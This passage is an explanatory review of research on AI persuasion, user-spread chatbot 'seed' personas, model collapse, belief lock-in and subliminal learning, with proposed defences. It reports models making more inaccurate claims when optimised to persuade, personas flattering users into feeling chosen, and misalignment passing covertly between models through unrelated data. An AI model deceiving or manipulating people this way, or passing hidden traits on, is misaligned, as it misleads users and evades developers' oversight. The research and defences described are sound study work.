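Tailoring replies to each person, which has caused the most public worry, had the smallest effect on persuasion. Choosing among replies required a second model that predicted how persuasive each would be. With the second model's help, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so restricting the largest commercial models would not prevent this kind of persuasion.

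Most of the changes that made the model more persuasive also made it state more checkable claims, and they tended to make those claims less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of settings had an estimated effect of 15.9 points and produced 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% (about seven) were inaccurate. The average setting produced 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

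The falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. A developer might therefore be able to make a persuasive model more honest without making it much less persuasive.

In the election experiments, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia (2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models know. If so, the political lean of training data may affect both which side a model favors and how accurately it argues.

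The number of claims may also explain why chatbots are now more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models' effect was 8.2 points larger than that of ordinary people, 5.9 points larger than that of professional canvassers and 4.6 points larger than that of elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against the AI.

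Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

### From opinions to actions

People may change their opinions without changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

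The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most petition signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions, but the worst for getting people to sign. The chatbot mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, while it increased signing mostly among those who already did. A chatbot can therefore advance an idea by getting people who already hold it to act, even if it changes no one's mind.

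Repeating an idea to a friend is also an action, so how far a chatbot moves opinions may be a poor guide to how far its ideas will spread. These experiments measured opinions, donations and signatures, but not how often participants repeated the arguments to friends, which the growth condition from epidemiology requires.

The effects also fade. In the comparison with human experts, the team questioned 2,782 participants again 5 to 10 months later. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Chatbots had also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

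### Whether this happens outside a survey

Researchers pay participants to read what the chatbot writes, but outside a study people can ignore it, and they also hear opposing arguments. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the influence of digital content depends on both how many people see it and how much it persuades each of them.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a political chatbot. They advertised one on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, only 73 wrote at least two messages. The team's survey found a lasting effect of 5 points. Even if all 73 people moved that much, the average shift among everyone who saw the advertisement would be about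 0.04 points.

The same team estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. This comparison favors chatbots because it assumes that they work as well outside a survey as in one, while video advertisements keep only 1% of their survey effect, the lowest guess among 12 experts. At the median guess of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than a chatbot.

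The objection is weaker for chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and nobody has to recruit them with advertisements. Opposing campaigns may cancel each other out, but a slant in a popular model reaches all its users at once, and there may be no organised response. Frequent use could also renew an effect that would otherwise fade. However, ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to win users over to one side. The experiments are good evidence of how much deliberate persuasion can sway a willing listener, but they probably overstate the influence of everyday conversations by a wide margin.

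A warning can reduce how much a model changes people's opinions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers and users can instruct a model to persuade, and that it may present information selectively. This cut the change in opinion by an estimated 48%, without a significant drop in general trust in AI. The cut looks smaller when averaged in points instead of percentages, at 2.1 points when unwarned participants moved about 8.4. Also telling participants which side the model would take had no detectable further effect. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or a human, so saying that the speaker is a machine is not enough. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also makes people harder to persuade of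 true claims.

### Suggestions and borrowed words

A model can also influence people without arguing. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and secretly favoured one side. They were more likely to argue for that side in the post and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. Most did not notice that the assistant was biased.

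Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this to subjects such as the death penalty in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. The suggestions shifted opinions more when people received them while writing than when they read similar points as a list. Warning people about the bias did not reduce the effect, whereas warnings about persuasive chatbots did. People may find it harder to resist a sentence they are about to use as their own than one from an opponent.

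Someone who accepts a writing assistant's suggestion and publishes the post has passed the idea on, whether or not they come to believe it. This reverses the usual order, in which a person is persuaded in conversation first and may pass the idea on later. The suggestions also reach people who weren't looking for the idea, because they opened the assistant to write.

Changes in vocabulary give a rough idea of how widely models' habits spread. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched millions of abstracts for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that models had helped write at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. Much of this is text that models wrote and people published under their own names.

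Speech is better evidence than writing that people pick up a model's words and use them on their own. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) found that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that a model had edited. "Delve" carries no opinion, so its spread shows that people absorb a model's style, which is easier to trace than its beliefs.

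### Personas that users pass on

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users began announcing online that they had "awakened" a being in their chatbot. Adele Lopez (2025) described the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. These chatbot personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness, which are also common themes when agents talk to one another. Their users posted the texts on Reddit and founded forums for them. Some shared "seeds", short prompts meant to call up a similar persona in someone else's chat, or "spores", longer files meant to restore one particular persona, sometimes in another company's model.

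The posts and prompts are public, so their existence is well documented. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half produced a persona of the expected kind, even in the newer ChatGPT 5. Lopez found almost no such posts from before January 2025. Their number rose sharply at the start of April, shortly after an update to GPT-4o, and declined in August, when OpenAI temporarily retired that model. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the model mattered a great deal.

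It is much less certain how common or harmful the personas are. Lopez found the cases by reading through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. This method finds only people who chose to post, so it cannot show what share of users had such an experience. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as predictors, but had no comparison group of similar, unaffected users. The judgement that most of the personas harm their users also comes from reading posts.

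A seed, like a chain letter, spreads because its readers send it on. Unlike a chain letter, it doesn't have to contain its whole message, because it prompts the model to write a new version for each reader, and the model can also answer that reader's doubts. This is closer to Sperber's idea of reconstruction than to copying. The seed also depends on the model, so a developer can weaken every copy at once by changing the product, which nobody could do to a chain letter.

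A commenter on the post objected that the word "parasitic" leaves out what the users believe. Someone who thinks a conscious being needs help has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, and describing Christianity as a text that infects its hosts would similarly leave out what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a relationship can be parasitic even if the host is willing, and that the personas often flatter users into feeling specially chosen. The commenter's point still matters because predicting which seeds people will post next requires knowing why they post them.

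It is also unclear how much of the pattern spread from person to person. GPT-4o seems to have produced these personas for some users who had never seen a seed, and users complained that others had stolen insights they believed were their own. Many similar cases could therefore have come from one widely used model. To distinguish these cases from person-to-person spread, researchers would need to know how many people try a seed they come across, and how many of those later post one. Some users also post long manifestos with the stated aim of getting them into the training data of the next models.

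## Training new models on text written by older ones

People publish text that models wrote, crawlers collect it, and developers train new models on it. Developers also deliberately train new models on model-written text. Users who post manifestos for future models to read are relying on this loop, which would run without them. Over many rounds, training on model-written text could reduce the variety of ideas in models or strengthen the opinions they already have. It could also pass on a preference through text that never mentions it. Researchers have produced each of these effects, mostly in small experiments that leave out what developers do to prevent them.

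### How much of the web models write

The estimates differ widely, partly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Share written or edited by models |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English, August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | Pages in English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The same, published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
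| Graphite | New articles in English, early 2026 | 50% |

All three teams sampled pages from Common Crawl. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used 5.1 million pages and corrected for the detectors' errors. They found that the overall share of AI-generated pages has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. The share is about 30% on .com sites and 6% on .gov and .edu sites. Graphite, a marketing agency, reports in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that the AI-written share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. Both can be true, because the overall share can keep rising as new pages replace and outnumber old ones.

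If a detector wrongly flags a fraction *f* of human pages and misses a fraction *m* of model-written ones, the true share is

(share flagged − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*).

Graphite used three detectors, which wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed between 0.1% and 2% of test articles written by a model. Errors of this size change an estimate of 50% by less than a percentage point. But Graphite did not test the detectors on model-written articles that a person had then edited.

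The gap between 10% and 33% probably arose because the two teams counted pages differently. Pew's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) counted only pages with significant signs of AI authorship, while Visokay and colleagues left out pages with under 500 characters of text. Detector error is a less likely explanation. Pew used one of the detectors that Visokay and colleagues used. That detector flags about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so it would have to miss about 70% of model-written pages for the two figures to agree.

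These figures don't measure the share of model-written text in training data, which depends on which text developers keep. About four fifths of the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured came from sites that few other sites link to, so a developer who favours widely linked sites would collect less model-written text.

Developers can more easily control their own use of such text, because they know where it came from. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model, often to make a smaller and cheaper model. They also use older models to rewrite documents, filter web pages and grade answers. During preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, older models may write the candidate answers, rank them or both.

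### How variety disappears

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when successive models train on earlier models' output. It can happen without anyone preferring one view to another, as the example of a normal distribution, or bell curve, shows.

Suppose people's opinions on a tax follow a normal distribution with variance *σ*². The first "model" takes *n* opinions and fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those opinions most probable. The next model sees only *n* opinions drawn from the first model's distribution, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample always lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the expected result is (1 − 1/*n*) times the variance it came from. After *t* generations, the expected variance is

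(1 − 1/*n*)^*t* · *σ*².

With *n* = 100, about 37% is left after 100 generations. With *n* = 10,000, 99% is left.

The mean moves too. Its expected squared distance from the original mean is

(1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*) · *σ*²,

which is exactly the variance that has disappeared. After 100 generations of 100 samples, the average opinion has typically moved by 0.8 of the original standard deviation, as often towards one side as the other. Each chain therefore ends up with a narrow range of opinions, and chance decides where that range lies.

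Rare views are especially likely to be lost. If one document in 100 expresses a view, a random sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on that sample would have no example of the view to pass on.

Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2024 with the *Nature* paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the outcome changes if developers add model-written text to the old data instead of replacing it. In the tax example, the *k*th fit to the growing collection multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(*nk*²). The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds *π*²/6, or about 1.64, so the total fraction of expected variance lost stays below about 1.64/*n* however many generations follow.

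| What each generation trains on | Expected variance left after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| 100 samples from the last model | 37% |
| 99 samples from the last model and 1 new one from people | 68% |
| 90 samples from the last model and 10 new ones from people | 95% |
| All earlier data and 100 samples from the last model | 98% |

By the end of the last chain, only 1% of the collection comes from people, but that is still enough to prevent collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable for normal distributions when generated data fully replaces the earlier data, and likewise finds that even 1% real data changes that outcome.

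A real model is more complicated than a bell curve. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error besides small samples: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best version of the model. More data doesn't necessarily fix either problem. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even keeping the old data and adding to it prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites settings in which mixing a small proportion of synthetic data into real data did serious damage and others in which it helped.

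Part of the dispute is over what "collapse" means, since researchers have used at least eight definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), for example, counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model could meet that definition and still be better than its predecessor. Researchers agree much more widely that replacing all human text is harmful and that keeping a good supply of it helps. The public web is closer to the second case, because most old pages stay online.

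### Whether opinions get stronger

A model trained on synthetic text can become more biased before it becomes less capable. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained models on synthetic text and tested how well they guessed the occupations of men and women from short biographies. The gap between the sexes stayed at roughly 11 to 13 when the training text was written by humans. It generally grew with synthetic text, reaching 15 to 20 in one version. This happened before scores on a general knowledge test fell significantly, so a developer who watched only that test would have missed the change.

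Wang and colleagues found that political bias can also grow over repeated training in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is typical by giving newer models one of seven traits and training each generation on the previous one's output. The traits included sycophancy, contempt for people, pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA, and a mystical "bliss" much like the spiral personas that ChatGPT users had passed around.

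When each generation started from the same original model and learned from its predecessor's answers or documents, the traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, the bliss trait lasted 20 generations without getting stronger. In the tests with documents, which most resemble pretraining, a trait grew by at least 15 points out of 100 in only 12 of 270 runs. Small changes could also prevent growth. A superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started it with 24 examples, but almost vanished within six generations when they used 26. When traits grew, the text usually got worse, and one model eventually answered almost entirely in lucky emojis.

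With preference training, by contrast, traits grew reliably, often while the answers stayed coherent. Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. When they instead restarted from the original model each time, most of the growth disappeared, so restarting from an earlier model is a fairly simple safeguard. The experiment makes the strong assumption that users always favour the newer answers, but a company that keeps updating one model on its users' ratings could come close to it.

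### Does the chain still end at the prior?

Griffiths and Kalish proved that a chain of learners with the same prior, each learning only from the one before, converges to that prior. Ren and colleagues applied this result to language models in 2024. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), Ren's team proved that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's initial biases if learning from context works roughly like Bayes' rule.

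Developers break the theorem's conditions when they filter training data. In the earlier two-hypothesis example, A had a prior of 0.8, and each learner saw one piece of data that pointed to the previous learner's hypothesis 90% of the time. Suppose a developer discards some of the data pointing to A and draws replacements, and the learners don't account for the filtering.

| Share of data for A that the filter discards | Long-run chance that a learner holds A |
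|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.46 |
| All | 0.31 |

The chain's long-run outcome still doesn't depend on where it started, but the filter now affects it. Even a perfect filter doesn't remove A, because one contrary example lowers a learner's chance of choosing A only from 0.8 to 0.31.

Retraining for chosen traits has a more direct effect because it changes the prior. If the developer gives every generation a prior of 0.3 for A, an unfiltered chain ends at 0.3. If some human text enters at every step, the chain never depends on the prior alone. The theorem is therefore a reasonable guide when developers do nothing, but it poorly predicts what happens to models that they filter, retrain and test.

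Guo and colleagues tested the effect of filtering by training two 7-billion-parameter language models on their own output for ten generations, starting from the original weights each time. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this score rose to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31. Keeping a random 70% of the passages did not prevent the decline, but keeping the best 70% did, as judged by whether another model could answer questions about a passage, summarise it and find it free of contradictions. This filter selects for clarity rather than truth, so a clearly written falsehood could pass it.

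### When people and models confirm each other

People are also part of the loop. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn them again from the people they have convinced. A false belief could become so established this way that new evidence no longer changes it.

Their mathematical version has *N* − 1 people and one AI, all estimating the same quantity. Each person makes new observations and also consults the AI, which combines everyone's estimates. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own views, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence. If *λ*₁ is the weight the AI gives each person and *λ*₂ the weight each person gives the AI, the group settles on a false value when

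(*N* − 1) · *λ*₁ · *λ*₂ > 1.

The product is the factor by which old evidence grows each time it passes from people to the AI and back. If the product is above 1, recycled evidence grows exponentially and outweighs new observations, so early errors are never corrected. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1.

The condition is harder to meet if the AI averages people's views instead of adding up their confidence. It then gives each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, so the product equals *λ*₂ and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows. In the model, people never talk to one another, and the AI has no information of its own.

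The team then simulated the loop with 100 agents running on GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that could read all their opinions. Over 200 rounds, the agents converged on a position near one end of the scale on all four topics. This is weak evidence about people, because copies of one model would be expected to converge when they have been told to trust an authority and have no other evidence.

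The usage data come from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations mentioned earlier. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations from one year and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a new version. Among the most active users, the estimated effect of a new version was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

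The researchers say they don't know why the drops happened. A new version may be useful for different tasks. What people type is also an indirect measure of what they believe, since someone who asks ChatGPT about fewer political subjects may hold the same opinions as before. An experiment that randomly assigned people to different versions would provide much stronger evidence.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

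Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that one model can pass a preference to another through unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. A student model trained on the remaining answers became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. This training changed the student's weights, whereas the *Thought Virus* experiment put such numbers in an agent's context. Other traits, including misalignment, can also pass between models this way, through code or written reasoning as well as numbers.

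The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, and a short argument explains why. Let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let the matrix *J* record how much each output on the training text changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. To reduce the squared difference, the student takes a step

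*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*,

where *η* is a small positive number. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change gives

*s* · *d* = *η* |*Jd*|²,

which cannot be negative. Whatever the text is about, the student's step has no component away from the teacher, and it has one towards the teacher unless the preference left the outputs unchanged.

Suppose that training the teacher to prefer owls raised one of its weights by 3 and another by 1, in proportion to how much each affects the preference. If only the first weight affects the numbers the teacher writes, a student trained to match them raises that weight by 3 and leaves the other unchanged. It gains about 3 × 3 = 9 units of preference, compared with the teacher's 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. In a model with a different starting point, the same weight may not affect the preference for owls.

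The proof covers only one small step, and real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) follows a small image classifier through a full training run. The student model saw only random noise and learned to copy three of the teacher's outputs that had no assigned meaning, yet it could then recognise handwritten digits with 55% accuracy. During training, 78% of the student's steps pointed slightly towards the teacher's skill. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed that way, accuracy fell to 10%, the level expected by chance.

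Researchers disagree about how easily this happens in language models. Many experiments use LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by restricting how the weights can change. A number called the rank sets how tight the restriction is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights freely. The effect also depended on the instructions. One student model was trained under ChatGPT's standard instructions on numbers written by a wolf-loving model. It mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers under the same instructions, but in about 1% under another model's instructions.

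*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) examines how a student model picks up a teacher model's preference from numbers the teacher generated. Some students were trained with LoRA, which restricts changes to the weights more tightly at lower ranks. When the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank. A rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained without restrictions. Other methods of keeping a student close to its original weights, a standard precaution against unwanted changes, also strengthened the effect, as did training on more numbers. Unrestricted training could still pass on the preference, but it needed far more data than LoRA.

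A shared starting point helps a student model pick up its teacher's traits but is not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small models that differed in starting weights, data or design. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any control student did, by a median of 35 percentage points. When their designs differed, 14% did, by a median of 2.5 points. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student from another model family did not improve.

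It is also uncertain what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that learning from a teacher that prefers owls may make the concept of owls activate more often in the student without passing on that preference.

Text from the open web transmits this effect poorly because it comes from many models and people often edit it. The risk is greater when a company trains several assistants from one base model and uses the output of one to train the next.

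### What the remedies would miss

Keeping human text in the training data is the best-supported remedy for lost variety, and archives from before ChatGPT's release are the safest source. But they contain nothing about later events, so developers also need new human text. Government and university sites have the least model-written text, but a collection drawn mainly from them would overrepresent official and academic views. Adding human text also does not remove hidden preferences from synthetic text in the same dataset.

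Filtering by content can remove propaganda or insults that one model would pass to the next. It would miss subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data such as lists of numbers, because that data contains nothing objectionable. *SynthSentry* (2026) proposes screening training collections with software that detects model-written text. This could keep out unwanted pages whether or not their content looks harmful, but it doesn't help with synthetic text that developers choose to use.

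Provenance records are more useful here if they name the model that wrote each text and the base model it was built from. A developer could then avoid training a student on text from a teacher with the same base, which a "synthetic" label alone would not make possible. This would greatly weaken the effect, though Tang's results suggest that it might sometimes persist.

Changing the text can also break the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed it. But rewriting leaves most planted claims intact, and shuffling doesn't work reliably for every model. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred at the same frequencies, one family of small models still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect.

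*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that, unlike most others, doesn't require knowing which trait to look for. A developer has the suspect teacher write several datasets on different tasks and trains a separate copy of the base model on each. The skills these copies learn vary with the task, but a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. The method finds the most consistent change, which the developer can exaggerate to see how it affects behaviour and then remove. In tests on animal preferences, it identified the animal and suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. The method always finds some consistent change, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to judge whether the exaggerated behaviour is a problem.
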